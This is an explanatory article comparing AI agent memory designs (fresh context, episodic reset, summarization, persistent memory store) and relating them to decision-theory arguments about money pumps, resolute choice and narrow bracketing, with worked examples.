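# Fresh Context or Persistent Memory: How an AI Agent's Memory Design Affects Its Consistency Across Decisions

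## What does an AI agent carry from one decision to the next?

An AI agent is a program that turns a language model's replies into actions, such as making a purchase, sending a message or editing a file. The model writes each reply in response to a text called the prompt. Agents often make a long series of decisions this way. Whether those decisions are consistent depends partly on the model and partly on the agent's memory design, which is what the software lets the model read about its earlier decisions. Some agents start each decision with no record of earlier ones. Others give the model the whole conversation, a summary of it, or notes from weeks ago. Philosophers and economists have studied consistency across a series of choices since the 1950s, largely through imagined traders who lose money by following their own preferences. These examples are also useful for comparing memory designs.

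### Two routes from past to present

A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In ordinary use the weights do not change between calls, so the same mathematical function receives the first offer and the hundredth. Agents can still adapt. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, describes agents that improve without weight updates by accumulating and reusing experience. The survey also counts the weights as one place where an agent's past can be stored, but the commercial agents described below rely on text.

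In its developer documentation, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, describes each text generation request as "independent and stateless". Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for programmers building on its Claude models, tells them to send the full conversation history with every request. A chat therefore appears to have a memory because the software adds the model's reply and the user's next message to the text, then submits the whole thing again. Both companies will now store the conversation on their own servers if a developer prefers, but this changes little besides who holds the text. OpenAI still bills for all the earlier tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) as input to each new reply.

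The history in a model's context need not be true. Anthropic notes that a developer can write the earlier "assistant" turns, so an experimenter can give a model a record of losses it never incurred and see what it does next.

An agent's earlier decision can affect a later one only through the text supplied to the model or through what the decision changed in the world. If an agent bought shares on Monday, the shares are in the account on Tuesday, whatever text the model is given that morning.

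### Four memory designs

The simplest design gives each decision a **fresh context**. The software writes a prompt containing the instructions, the current offer and any facts the developer thinks necessary. After the model replies, the software carries out the choice and discards the exchange. The next prompt starts again from the same instructions. A single request to Anthropic's Messages API with no earlier turns attached works this way.

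An agent with an **episodic reset** keeps information during a task but loses it before the next one. Ding and colleagues describe the usual cycle, in which the agent receives a task, reasons about it, calls tools, answers or acts, and resets. During the episode, the software adds each tool result to a transcript, which the model reads before its next step. The next episode starts without that transcript. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, works this way when its notes feature is off. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session begins with a fresh context window. The context window is the maximum amount of text that a model can handle in one request. Where the designer puts the boundary between episodes affects what the agent can recall. A trading agent that resets each night can recall its morning purchase at noon, but not the next day.

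**Summarization**, which developers also call compaction, deals with histories that outgrow the window. OpenAI's Responses API is one example. The developer sets a threshold, and when the conversation crosses it the server condenses the earlier context, removes the original from what the model reads, and lets the model carry on. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, write the operation down compactly. Let *x* be the original task and *y* everything that the model has produced so far. A summarizer *S* takes both and returns a shorter text:

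*ỹ* = *S*(*x*, *y*)

The model then continues from (*x*, *ỹ*) instead of (*x*, *y*), so if two different histories yield the same summary, the model will treat them alike from then on unless it can look up the original. In most systems the summary is ordinary prose that a person could check, but OpenAI returns an encrypted item that it does not intend people to interpret.

Some agents already have their context summarized in the middle of trading. In *REMORY*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a model on a paper-trading account, which uses simulated money. Over four days in September 2026, its context was compacted into a summary 56 times. The agent's input grew with each exchange and shrank at each summary.

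The last design adds a **memory store** that outlasts the session. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives a worked example in which a user asks for help with a customer's complaint:

1. The model asks to see its memory directory before it starts on the task.
2. The developer's application returns a list of files, among them one on refund policies and one on customer service guidelines.
3. The model opens the guidelines, and the application supplies the text.
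4. The model drafts its response with the guidelines in view. As it works, it can write new notes or correct old ones.
5. A later conversation can read the same files, provided that the application connects it to the same store.

A memory store of this kind holds only some of the information from an agent's earlier work. Information can be missing from a later decision because the model never wrote it down or because it did not open the right file.

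Real agents combine these designs, and Claude Code uses all four in some form. A new session starts without the old transcript but loads the notes Claude has written for itself, up to the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. When the context window is nearly full, as Anthropic explains, the program replaces the conversation with a structured summary and then rereads up to five recently modified files. It can also pass research to a subagent, which works in a separate context window and sends back only a summary and a little metadata. The four names describe what a model can read at a particular decision, so a single product may need more than one of them. In one afternoon, the same agent may decide with a full transcript, then with a summary, then with only its notes.

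### Forgetting a trade does not undo it

World state is everything that persists whether or not the agent remembers it, including holdings, debts, files and promises to other people. An agent that forgets a trade still owns what it bought and still owes any money it borrowed to buy it. Ding and colleagues similarly count partly completed purchases, permissions and open commitments as persistent state, although people wouldn't normally call them memories.

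An agent's memory and the state of the world it works in can persist separately. *No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) compares agents that start every task with a clean memory and a clean world to agents that work through up to 40 tasks in one session. In the long sessions built on GAIA2, a simulated smartphone with email, calendar and contacts, both memory and world carry over, including the agent's mistakes. The sessions built on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, keep the conversation but reset the code before each task, so the agent remembers repairs that are no longer there.

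In the remaining combination, the world persists but the agent's memory does not. This happens when a programmer opens a new Claude Code session on yesterday's project with the notes switched off. This case is probably the most awkward for a trader, because gains and losses keep accumulating in the account while the explanation for them is lost.

Many developers put the current balance and holdings into the prompt. This helps, but it leaves out why the model has those holdings and what it planned to do next.

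A file is part of the world state while it is on disk and becomes memory when the model reads it. In one of the GAIA2 sequences, an agent wrote a script that fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. The script stayed on disk, and the agent reused it in later tasks with the hidden limit still in place. If the model runs the script without reading it, the earlier decision to set that limit affects the new result without appearing in the prompt.

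### Preferences, lotteries and Independence

Calling a series of choices inconsistent requires an account of consistent choice. The standard account is expected utility theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives its slogan as "choose the act with the highest expected utility".

The theory starts from preferences, which rank options in pairs. Options may be certain, such as $1 million in hand, or they may be lotteries, which assign probabilities to several outcomes. The literature uses "prospect" for both. An agent satisfies the theory if one can assign a number *u*, its utility, to every outcome so that the agent always ranks prospects by their probability-weighted average. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, a book-length treatment, states the condition as follows. The agent finds prospect X at least as good as prospect Y exactly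 when

Σ *u*(*o*) *p*X(*o*) ≥ Σ *u*(*o*) *p*Y(*o*)

where *p*X(*o*) is the probability of outcome *o* under X, and the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

For prospects with finitely many outcomes, four axioms guarantee that such a utility function exists. Completeness requires the agent to prefer one of any two prospects or be indifferent between them. Transitivity requires an agent that finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, to find X at least as good as Z. Continuity rules out infinite jumps in value. Independence, the most disputed of the four in discussions of sequential choice, requires that mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, leave the preference between them unchanged. If an agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer "X with probability *p*, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability *p*, otherwise Z", for any *p* above zero.

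An example from *Money-Pump Arguments* shows how easily a sensible-looking person can violate it. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a one-in-two chance of $3 million, to avoid the risk of ending with nothing. The same person prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, because both options now risk leaving them with nothing and $3 million is the better prize. But each option in the second pair is just a two-thirds chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair and a one-third chance of getting nothing.

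No utility function fits both choices. Set the utility of nothing at zero. The first preference then requires

*u*($1M) > ½ *u*($3M)

and the second requires

⅓ *u*($3M) > ⅔ *u*($1M), which is the same as ½ *u*($3M) > *u*($1M).

The two contradict each other as a matter of arithmetic, but whether the person has done anything wrong is a separate question. A defender of Independence can reply that the added chance of nothing is the same on both sides and so should not affect the choice. A critic can answer that certainty has value in itself, and that adding a chance of nothing removes it.

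Gustafsson defends the axiom. He argues that agents who violate it can end up paying for something they could have kept for free. His argument assumes decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what can still be reached from it.

### The three-trade money pump

The best-known argument of this type concerns preferences that run in a circle. Gustafsson traces the first example to Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes in 1955, who credited it to Norman Dalkey; the name "money pump" came ten years later. In Gustafsson's retelling, a dean offers a new recruit three contracts: A, a full professorship at $5,000; B, an associate professorship at $5,500; and C, an assistant professorship at $6,000. The recruit prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs only $500, but prefers C to A because it pays $1,000 more. These preferences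 form a cycle even though the recruit has a reason for each one.

Suppose an agent with these preferences starts with A, each swap costs $1, and every preference is strong enough that the agent will still pay to swap.

| Offer | Gives up | Receives | Reason for accepting | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and $1 | C | Prefers C to A | $1 |
| 2 | C and $1 | B | Prefers B to C | $2 |
| 3 | B and $1 | A | Prefers A to B | $3 |

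After three trades, the agent has what it started with but is $3 poorer. The $1 fee is only for illustration. In Gustafsson's formal version, the agent pays only at the last trade, and the argument assumes only that it would pay some amount, however small, to get an option it strictly prefers.

The agent in the table chooses myopically, treating each offer as the only one it will face. It can lose money without any memory, because to accept an offer it needs to know only what it holds, what it is being offered and which of the two it prefers, and a fresh context can supply all of that. After the third trade it holds A again, so the prompt for a fourth offer could be identical to the first, unless it also reports the cash balance. A model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt would keep accepting until its money ran out.

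Cyclic preferences don't always ruin an agent in this way. Gustafsson finds the standard version of the pump unconvincing, because an agent that knows the whole series of offers in advance can foresee where the trades lead and stop partway. He constructs other sequences designed to exploit agents with foresight. The three-trade pump is also hypothetical. It shows what would happen to an agent with cyclic preferences, but doesn't establish whether any particular language model has them.

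### What goes wrong, and where the fault lies

An agent can go wrong over a series of decisions in several ways that look alike from outside, because each leaves it worse off than it needed to be. Sorting these failures by the role memory plays in them is useful for comparing memory designs.

Some anomalies **do not depend on memory**. The main example is a preference cycle, which takes at least three comparisons to detect. Each choice in the cycle follows from the agent's preferences alone, so wiping the memory between trades does not remove it. Keeping the memory does not repair the preferences either, but it might stop the losses, because an agent that can see it has paid $3 to get back to A may well refuse to repeat the cycle.

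Other errors come from **reading the past**. An agent commits the sunk-cost error when it continues with a failing project because of money it has already spent and can't recover. It chases losses when it raises its stakes to win back what it has lost. Both errors require some sign of earlier spending or losses, which a model in a truly fresh context doesn't have. Li and colleagues describe a related effect in reasoning tasks. Old material in the transcript anchors what the model writes next, and a model that can solve a problem from a clean start often fails after rereading its own flawed attempt. This is evidence that visible history can do harm, but not yet evidence that it does so in decisions about money.

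A third kind of failure comes from **forgetting the past**, which typically breaks a plan. Suppose an agent intends to buy an outbound flight today and a separate return flight tomorrow, because the two together are cheaper than any round trip. It buys the first ticket, which is non-refundable, and then its context resets. The next day, the agent is asked for the best way to make the journey, and it buys a round trip. Each purchase was reasonable given what the model could read, and its preferences contain no cycle. The first ticket is wasted because the agent made the second decision without knowing about the first. A line in the prompt listing the ticket would probably have prevented this, which is one reason to distinguish memory from world state when diagnosing such failures.

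The sorting suggests a simple test, which is to give a model the same decision twice, once with the record of its earlier choices and once without. Without the record, losses from a cycle should persist, sunk-cost errors should decrease, and broken plans should become more common. In practice, the groups overlap. A model with a fresh context can still chase earlier losses if it sees that an account opened with $10,000 and now holds $7,000. A summary can lead to both sunk-cost errors and broken plans if it mentions the $3,000 loss but omits the plan to hold the shares until Friday.

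## Do money-pump arguments assume an agent without memory?

Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that what is rational at a choice point depends only on what the agent can still reach from there. A common objection is that this describes an agent with no memory. The recruit in the dean's office could remember having paid twice and refuse to pay again, or could decide before the first offer to turn everything down. Separability seems to rule out both responses. If the objection is right, money pumps work against an agent that starts every decision in a fresh context, but not against one that keeps its transcript.

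The objection confuses what an agent knows with what it treats as a reason.

### Remembering the past and acting on it

In *Rationality, Constitutions, and the Ethics of Rules*, McClennen (1993) describes separability using a decision tree, which is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they occur. Separability requires an agent at any point in the tree to choose as it would if everything before that point were removed and it faced the remaining choices from scratch ("de novo"). This requirement does not limit what the agent remembers.

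A chess player can satisfy separability even if she remembers every move of the game, as long as she chooses her next move by looking only at the position. She does need some facts about the past. For example, she can castle only if her king has not moved, so whether it has moved affects which positions she can still reach. Separability allows this use of memory, but it doesn't allow an agent to prefer one move to another merely because of how the game got there.

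Conversely, an agent without memory can violate separability. Suppose a developer writes two prompts for a model that has no record of earlier calls. Both give the same cash balance, holdings and offer, but one adds that the account lost $3,000 last week. If the model reliably accepts the offer in one case and refuses it in the other, it violates separability. The balances must be equal because, if the loss had left the account smaller, the final outcomes would differ too, and a change of choice could be consistent with separability.

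Money-pump arguments also require more knowledge than a forgetful agent is likely to have. Gustafsson holds that a money pump counts against an agent's preferences only if the agent knows the whole series of offers in advance. Otherwise the exploiter may know more than the agent, and losing money to someone better informed need not be irrational. Suppose a developer gives a model one offer per prompt and never mentions that others will follow. The model may lose money over the series, and the developer has good reason to care, but by Gustafsson's standard the loss does not show that the model's preferences are irrational.

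The objection is partly right, because some ways of escaping a money pump depend on memory. Piper (2014), in *The Money Pump Is Necessarily Diachronic*, a reply to Gustafsson, discusses the two best-known. Frederick Schick proposed that the trader look back, notice the pattern and stop. McClennen proposed that the trader resolve on a course of action and keep to it later. Piper concludes that an agent unable to remember the past and plan accordingly cannot choose rationally. This seems too strong, because an agent with consistent preferences and an accurate description of its position may never need either remedy. But an agent that does need one must have some record to work from.

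### How foresight can cost money

How an agent fares against a money pump depends on how it treats its own later choices. A myopic agent treats each decision as if it were the only one. A sophisticated chooser predicts its later choices and takes them into account. It does this by backward induction, working out what it would do at the last choice, taking that as given, and moving back one step at a time to the first. A resolute agent follows a plan it adopted earlier, even when it would choose differently without the plan.

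Some authors use "myopic" and "naive" differently. McClennen calls an agent myopic if it adopts a plan without noticing that it will predictably abandon the plan. Gustafsson calls this naive choice.

The three-trade pump, which leads from A to C to B and back to A, works on a myopic agent with cyclic preferences but not on one with foresight. Suppose that only the last trade carries a fee. The agent with foresight knows that if it accepted the second offer and got B, it would then pay the fee to trade B for A. It would rather keep C than end up with A minus the fee, so it would refuse the second offer. Knowing this, it accepts the first offer, trading A for C, and stops there without paying anything.

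In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, this kind of reasoning works against the agent. The agent has the same cyclic preferences, starts with A again, and knows that it will get up to three offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Myopic agent | Agent with foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A minus the fee | Refuses, because it already has A | Accepts, because refusing would lead to B |
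| 2 | B | Refuses, because it prefers A to B | Would accept, because refusing would lead to C |
| 3 | C | Accepts, because it prefers C to A | Would accept, because it prefers C to A |
| Final result | | C, with nothing paid | A minus the fee |

The agent with foresight pays for something it could have kept by refusing three times. The myopic agent doesn't foresee the result of its refusals, so it never pays to avoid it. It avoids paying only by luck, since it turned down B on the way to C even though it prefers B to C. A resolute agent could plan to refuse every offer and would keep A for free.

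The agent with foresight accepts the first offer and the series ends, so the loss takes only one decision and doesn't depend on memory. The pump could work on a model in a fresh context if the prompt described all three offers, the model had the cyclic preferences, and it reasoned backward through the series.

One could defend the agent's choice on the grounds that it had no way to make its later self refuse. Gustafsson accepts that the choice looks rational given the agent's preferences, but he criticises the preferences themselves, because they are why the agent could not count on keeping A.

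He also has a technical reason for preferring this pump to others that exploit agents with foresight. In one alternative, the exploiter repeats offers that the agent has refused. The agent must then predict how it would behave after an irrational choice, and it might reasonably doubt that it would be rational from then on. In the Upfront Money Pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the series, so the argument only has to assume that the agent stays rational, and expects to stay rational, at points it can reach without an irrational choice. If the agent's preferences also stay the same when the same small sum is added to each option, an exploiter can lengthen the series until the agent pays over $1 million.

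### The Independence Money Pump

Violations of Independence have more defenders than preference cycles, and Gustafsson has a separate money pump for them, which works on the agent from the earlier example. Let A be $1 million for certain, B a one-in-two chance of $3 million, and C nothing. The agent prefers A to B, but prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million to a two-in-three chance of $1 million.

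The agent starts with a ticket that depends on the roll of a die. If the die shows 1 to 4, which has probability *p* = 2/3, the agent gets B, a coin flip for $3 million. If it shows 5 or 6, the agent gets C. The ticket is therefore worth a one-in-three chance of $3 million, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. An exploiter describes two offers in advance:

1. Before the roll, the agent may pay $100 to make the ticket final. It pays the fee whatever the die shows.
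2. If the agent has not paid and the die shows 1 to 4, it may swap the coin flip for a certain $1 million.

The $100 fee is only an example. The argument requires a fee small enough that the agent would still prefer the one-in-three chance of $3 million, minus the fee, to the two-in-three chance of $1 million.

| Agent | Before the roll | After a roll of 1 to 4 | Overall prospect |
|---|---|---|---|
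| Myopic | Refuses to pay for a ticket it already has | Swaps the coin flip for $1 million | Two-in-three chance of $1 million |
| With foresight | Pays $100 | Receives no second offer | One-in-three chance of $3 million, minus $100 in every case |
| Resolute | Refuses, as planned | Refuses, as planned | One-in-three chance of $3 million |

The agent with foresight knows that it would accept the certain million after a good roll. If it refused the first offer, its ticket would in effect become a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which it likes less. So it pays $100 to rule out that later choice. Refusing both offers would have left it with the same ticket and $100 more, however the die and the coin landed.

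The myopic agent pays no fee, so this pump does not exploit it in Gustafsson's sense, but the agent ends with the prospect it ranked lowest before the roll. By that ranking, the resolute agent does best and the agent with foresight comes second, even though only the agent with foresight loses money to the exploiter. A test that added up the fees each agent paid would rate the myopic agent as highly as the resolute one.

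The myopic agent does lose money on a different pair of offers. Suppose it starts with a ticket that pays $1 million on a roll of 1 to 4. It pays $100 to exchange this for the ticket with the coin flip, because before the roll it prefers the one-in-three chance of $3 million. If the die then shows 1 to 4, the agent pays another $100 to exchange the coin flip for $1 million. It ends up with the same $1 million its first ticket would have paid, minus $200. If the die shows 5 or 6, the agent wins nothing and has lost $100. An agent with foresight would foresee switching back and refuse the first exchange.

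An agent can also violate Independence at a cost while making only one choice. Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, constructs such a case in general form. It can use the lotteries of the Allais paradox, a set of choices that the economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. A fair coin decides which of two choices the agent faces:

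- On heads, it chooses between $1 million for certain, minus a small fee, and a free gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- On tails, it chooses between a 10% chance of $5 million, minus a small fee in every case, and a free 11% chance of $1 million.

Many people prefer the certain million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If they would pay a small fee for each preference, they pay whichever way the coin lands. Before the toss, they have a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, all minus the fee. If they took the free option each time, they would have the same odds without paying the fee.

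The agent in this example has no earlier choice to remember or later choice to predict. It would avoid the fee only if it gave weight to the side of the coin that did not come up. A full transcript would not make it do so, because the agent can know all about that outcome and still consider it irrelevant.

### Two ways to let the past count

A defender of separability can ask why an event that did not happen should matter. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, retells Howard Raiffa's 1968 thought experiment. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones. An orange ball pays a fixed prize. A white ball gives the agent a choice between $1 million for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $5 million. At 8:55 the agent says what it would choose if it drew white. At 9:00 it draws a white ball, and at 9:05 it chooses. Raiffa asks whether the choice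 should depend on what an orange ball would have paid, and whether the answer at 9:05 should differ from the one at 8:55. For anyone who answers no to both, the usual Allais choices are inconsistent.

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, rejects the assumption that the agent should treat the rest of the tree as a new problem. In the passage Lotito quotes, Machina describes a risk the agent has already run as "consumed (or 'borne')" rather than irrelevant. An agent that escaped a one-in-three chance of getting nothing did face that chance, and its preferences may take this into account.

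The proposal has a simple formal version. Let *V* be a function that scores whole lotteries, with higher scores for preferred ones. Before the die roll, the agent with the ticket ranks its two possible plans like this:

*V*(B with probability 2/3, nothing with probability 1/3) > *V*(A with probability 2/3, nothing with probability 1/3)

After a good roll, an agent that ignores the past compares *V*(B) with *V*(A) and takes the certain million. Machina's agent still includes the one-in-three chance of nothing in the formula, as a risk it has already borne, so it makes the same comparison as before the roll and keeps the coin flip. It also doesn't pay the $100, because it can predict that it will refuse the swap.

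McClennen reaches a similar result by considering plans. His 1993 article opens its discussion with Ulysses, who wants to sail straight home but expects to change his mind when he hears the Sirens, so he has his crew tie him to the mast. Agents with foresight often have to pay for such protection. McClennen considers one that pays someone a small fee to make a choice it does not trust itself to make. At every stage, that agent is poorer than it would have been if it could have trusted itself. The $100 in the ticket example serves the same purpose as this fee.

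Decision theorists reject myopic choice because agents with foresight do better. McClennen argues that, by the same standard, resolute agents do better still, because they don't spend resources protecting themselves from their own later choices and they keep their freedom and flexibility. If an agent misses an outcome it prefers only because it habitually reconsiders its plans, it has a reason to change that habit.

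In his view, new information about the outcomes can justify changing a plan, and the case for resoluteness weakens if the agent doubts its own capacity to choose rationally. A good roll of the die does not count as new information in this sense, because the plan already covered it.

Lotito treats Machina's and McClennen's models as substantially equivalent, and under both the agent should keep its ticket. But the two models require different records. Machina's agent needs to know what risk it ran before the present choice. A prompt that said only "You hold a coin flip for $3 million. Swap it for $1 million?" would leave this out, though one more sentence could supply it. McClennen's agent needs to know what plan it adopted, or enough about the original problem to work the plan out again. Working it out again is compatible with the definition in Gustafsson's 2020 article, on which an agent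 can follow a plan intentionally even if it forms the intention only when it reaches the later choice.

### Gustafsson's case against resolute choice

*Money-Pump Arguments* distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects all of them as answers to the pumps. Their differences are easiest to see in the ticket example when the die has shown a 3, the agent holds the coin flip, and the exploiter is offering a guaranteed million.

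On the Counter-Preferential Approach, the agent follows its plan and refuses $1 million for certain, although it now prefers the million to the coin flip it keeps by refusing. Gustafsson considers this irrational. Before the roll, the plan was worth following because it led to a better prospect than the alternatives, but that reason no longer applies once the agent prefers the alternative.

On the Revision Approach, adopting the plan changes the agent's preferences, so the million no longer tempts it. The agent keeps its ticket, but only by giving up the preferences that the argument was directed against. Gustafsson therefore remarks that "the defeat of money pumps is a victory for money-pump arguments". On the Constraint Approach, the agent instead becomes unable to break its plan. Gustafsson replies that people can usually still break the plans they make. If some act at the start does remove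 the later option, that act is a choice the original problem did not include, and an exploiter could attach a cost to it.

Two further forms suppose that the agent cares about keeping to its plans. The Second-Order Approach treats this as a separate preference about how to act on its other preferences. Gustafsson answers that the agent's ordinary preferences should already cover everything it cares about. The Fine-Grained Approach includes it among those ordinary preferences by counting whether the agent kept its plan as part of the outcome. An agent that planned to take a coin flip could then consistently refuse a million if taking it meant breaking the plan. Gustafsson objects that this preference is irrational, because having made a plan is no reason to follow it. He similarly argues that if an agent hates being money-pumped, it should treat a lost chance to keep something for free as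 a sunk cost.

Under the Conservative Approach, an agent follows its plan unless it prefers to abandon it. This doesn't help the agent with the ticket, because that agent prefers the million. The approach is more useful to an agent with a preferential gap, which is a lack of preference between two options that remains when either is slightly improved. The rule against taking anything worse than an option already turned down is also more useful to such an agent.

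These objections are not equally strong. The objection that the agent acts against its own present preference is hard to avoid if preferences include everything the agent cares about. The reply to the Fine-Grained Approach depends on a claim about what an agent may reasonably want, and Gustafsson acknowledges that this departs from a purely formal decision theory. Someone who sees nothing irrational in valuing a kept commitment can accept the rest of his reasoning and still refuse the million. Gustafsson and McClennen mainly disagree about what to evaluate. McClennen judges a way of choosing by how well agents who use it do over the whole tree, while Gustafsson asks whether each choice serves what the agent wants at the time.

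### Plans in a built system

A claim about what is rational is not enough to predict how a built system will behave. A developer can write "keep the ticket if the die shows 1 to 4" into every prompt, and a model may follow the instruction whether or not philosophers think it should. The developer can also program the trading software to reject any swap outside the plan. Gustafsson could fairly say that this adds an option the original problem lacked, but the account would still keep its $100.

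The same gap between theory and behaviour can work against the developer. A model may abandon a plan that it can read in its prompt, even if McClennen is right that resolute agents do better. It also does not necessarily reason by backward induction just because a decision theorist recommends it, so researchers have to test whether a model keeps to its plans and whether it reasons this way.

Gustafsson needs only a possible case, because one of his principles holds that if certain preferences would force an agent to act irrationally in some possible situation, then rationality rules out those preferences in every situation. Developers, by contrast, are more likely to ask which offers their agent will actually receive and how much it will lose on them.

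For a particular agent, the theory is best read as a conditional prediction that the agent will pay if it has the relevant preferences, ignores everything it can no longer reach (separability), predicts its own choices correctly (foresight) and knows what offers are coming. Memory design most affects separability and knowledge of the coming offers, because both depend on the text in front of the model. Foresight also requires the model to reason well about its later choices, which stored text can't guarantee.

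Gustafsson adds that the agent's preferences stay the same throughout the series. Earlier work on planning often started from preferences that change. Lotito describes an example from the economist Peter Hammond in which a person would most like to try an addictive drug and then stop, but after starting will want to continue. The myopic person becomes addicted, the person with foresight never starts, and the resolute person starts and then stops as planned. The ticket holder is different because only its situation changes. If a model turns down a swap on Monday and accepts it on Tuesday, the reversal alone doesn't show whether its preferences or its situation changed, since both the situation and the wording of the prompt may have changed.

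The table compares the four memory designs on these assumptions. "Can fail" means that the model can read material that might change its choice.

| Design | Separability | Foresight | Knowledge of the coming offers | Stable preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh context | Meets it if the prompt gives only the present position and offers | Left to the prompt, which must describe the later choices | Fails unless the prompt lists them | Left to the prompt, since new wording may change the ranking |
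| Episodic reset | Can fail within an episode; after a reset, left to the new prompt | Left to the prompt; the model must also allow for its later loss of memory | Meets it within an episode once someone announces them; fails after a reset unless the new prompt repeats them | Can fail as the transcript grows |
| Summarization | Can fail if the summary mentions past choices or losses | Left to the summary, which must keep the later choices in view | Fails if the summary drops them | Can fail when a summary replaces the original text |
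| Memory store | Can fail even in a new session, if the model reads old notes | Left to the prompt and the notes | Meets it only if the model records them and later reads the record | Can fail as the notes change |

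## What can an agent lose by judging each decision separately?

A trading agent's result for the day is the sum of its results on each trade, but a model that sees only one offer at a time has to judge each trade on its own. Economists call this narrow bracketing, which means evaluating each decision separately even though the outcomes add up. A broad bracketer compares the combined outcomes.

Narrow bracketing overlaps with myopic choice. A myopic agent ignores its later decisions, while a narrow bracketer also ignores what it already holds and any other decision it faces at the same time. A narrow bracketer can therefore lose money even if its preferences contain no cycle.

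### What a single offer leaves out

Fallucchi and Kaufmann (2021), in *Narrow Bracketing in Work Choices*, give a definition that fits a model call well. Suppose a person faces two decisions, and let *C*(*X*, *Y*) be the option she picks from the set *X* when the other decision offers the set *Y*. She brackets narrowly if

*C*(*X*, *Y*) = *C*(*X*, *Y′*)

for every *Y* and *Y′*, so that her choice from *X* is the same whatever the other decision offers.

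A model that sees only *X* in a fresh context must meet this condition, because it reads the same text in both cases. Its replies may vary randomly between calls, but the probability of each reply can't depend on anything missing from the prompt. This is also true of more capable models.

Adding the agent's total wealth to the prompt would be enough if all earlier trades have settled. An agent that cares about its final wealth could then add each possible prize to that balance and compare the totals.

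Open positions are harder, because a single figure does not describe a bet that has yet to pay out. Suppose a risk-averse agent values a 50% chance of $100 at $45. It holds a ticket that pays $100 if a coin lands heads, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $100 on tails for $49. Judged alone, the offer is an even chance of gaining $51 or losing $49, and the agent refuses. But with both tickets it would be certain to collect $100, or $51 after paying for the second, which is better than keeping only a ticket it values at $45. To recognise the second ticket as a hedge, the agent needs to know that it holds the first, and its cash balance would not show that.

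### A pair of choices that wastes ten cents

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the standard example of narrow bracketing in 1981. In a small-stakes version, a person faces two decisions at once and will receive the sum of the results:

- **Decision 1:** A, a sure gain of $2.40, or B, a 25% chance to gain $10 and otherwise nothing.
- **Decision 2:** C, a sure loss of $7.50, or D, a 75% chance to lose $10 and otherwise nothing.

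Many people choose A and D. In the first decision, they avoid risk even though B is worth slightly more than A on average, at $2.50. In the second, they accept risk for a chance to escape the loss. This fits prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of risky choice, in which people tend to avoid risk over gains and seek it over losses.

Adding up the results shows the problem.

| Combined choice | With 25% probability | With 75% probability |
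|---|---|---|
| A and D | Gain $2.40 | Lose $7.60 |
| B and C | Gain $2.50 | Lose $7.50 |

B and C together offer the same odds as A and D, but each outcome is $0.10 better. If a single draw decided both lotteries, anyone who chose A and D would always finish with $0.10 less than someone who chose B and C. With separate draws, the person who chose A and D could still finish ahead by luck, but the odds would remain those in the table. Economists say that B and C "first-order stochastically dominate" A and D. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore choose B and C, whatever their attitude to risk.

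An agent can avoid the mistake if one prompt contains both decisions. If it has already taken A, listing the $2.40 in the prompt for decision 2 is too late. The agent can then only choose between a certain overall loss of $5.10 and the gamble in the top row of the table, and neither dominates the other. To choose B and C, it needed to know about decision 2 when it made decision 1.

### The Rabin–Weizsäcker theorem

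*Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices* (Rabin and Weizsäcker, 2009) proves that every narrow bracketer will choose a dominated combination in some pair of independent decisions with two options each, unless its preferences show constant absolute risk aversion. The problem therefore extends well beyond agents like the one in the example, which avoids risk over gains and seeks it over losses.

The proof uses two quantities. The certainty equivalent of a lottery *L*, written *c*(*L*), is the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as *L*. The risk premium *π*(*L*) is the lottery's average payout minus *c*(*L*), which is how much the agent would give up on average to avoid the risk. The lottery *L* + *s* adds a fixed amount *s* to every prize in *L*. An agent has constant absolute risk aversion if *π*(*L* + *s*) = *π*(*L*) for every *L* and *s*.

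Suppose the premium does change, and *π*(*L*) is larger than *π*(*L* + *s*) by an amount *d*. An exploiter picks a very small sum *ε* and offers two choices:

1. *L*, or a sure payment of *c*(*L*) + *ε*. The agent takes the sure payment.
2. *L* + *s*, or a sure payment of *c*(*L* + *s*) − *ε*. The agent takes the lottery.

The agent ends up with *L* + *s* + *c*(*L*) + *ε*. The opposite choices would have given it *L* + *c*(*L* + *s*) − *ε*. Both totals contain the same risk, so only the sure amounts differ, and the opposite choices are better by

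*c*(*L* + *s*) − *c*(*L*) − *s* − 2*ε* = *π*(*L*) − *π*(*L* + *s*) − 2*ε* = *d* − 2*ε*.

This is positive whenever *ε* is small enough. In Tversky and Kahneman's pair, *L* is B and *s* is −$10, because subtracting $10 from both prizes of B gives D.

Even an agent that always avoids risk can lose money by judging each decision separately. Suppose it values every prize *x* at √*x*, which makes it risk-averse for all amounts. An even chance of $0 or $100 is worth $25 to it, so it accepts a sure $26 instead. An even chance of $100 or $200 is worth about $145.71 to it, so it turns down a sure $145 and keeps the lottery. Together, these choices give it an even chance of $126 or $226. The opposite choices would have given it an even chance of $145 or $245, which is $19 more in each case.

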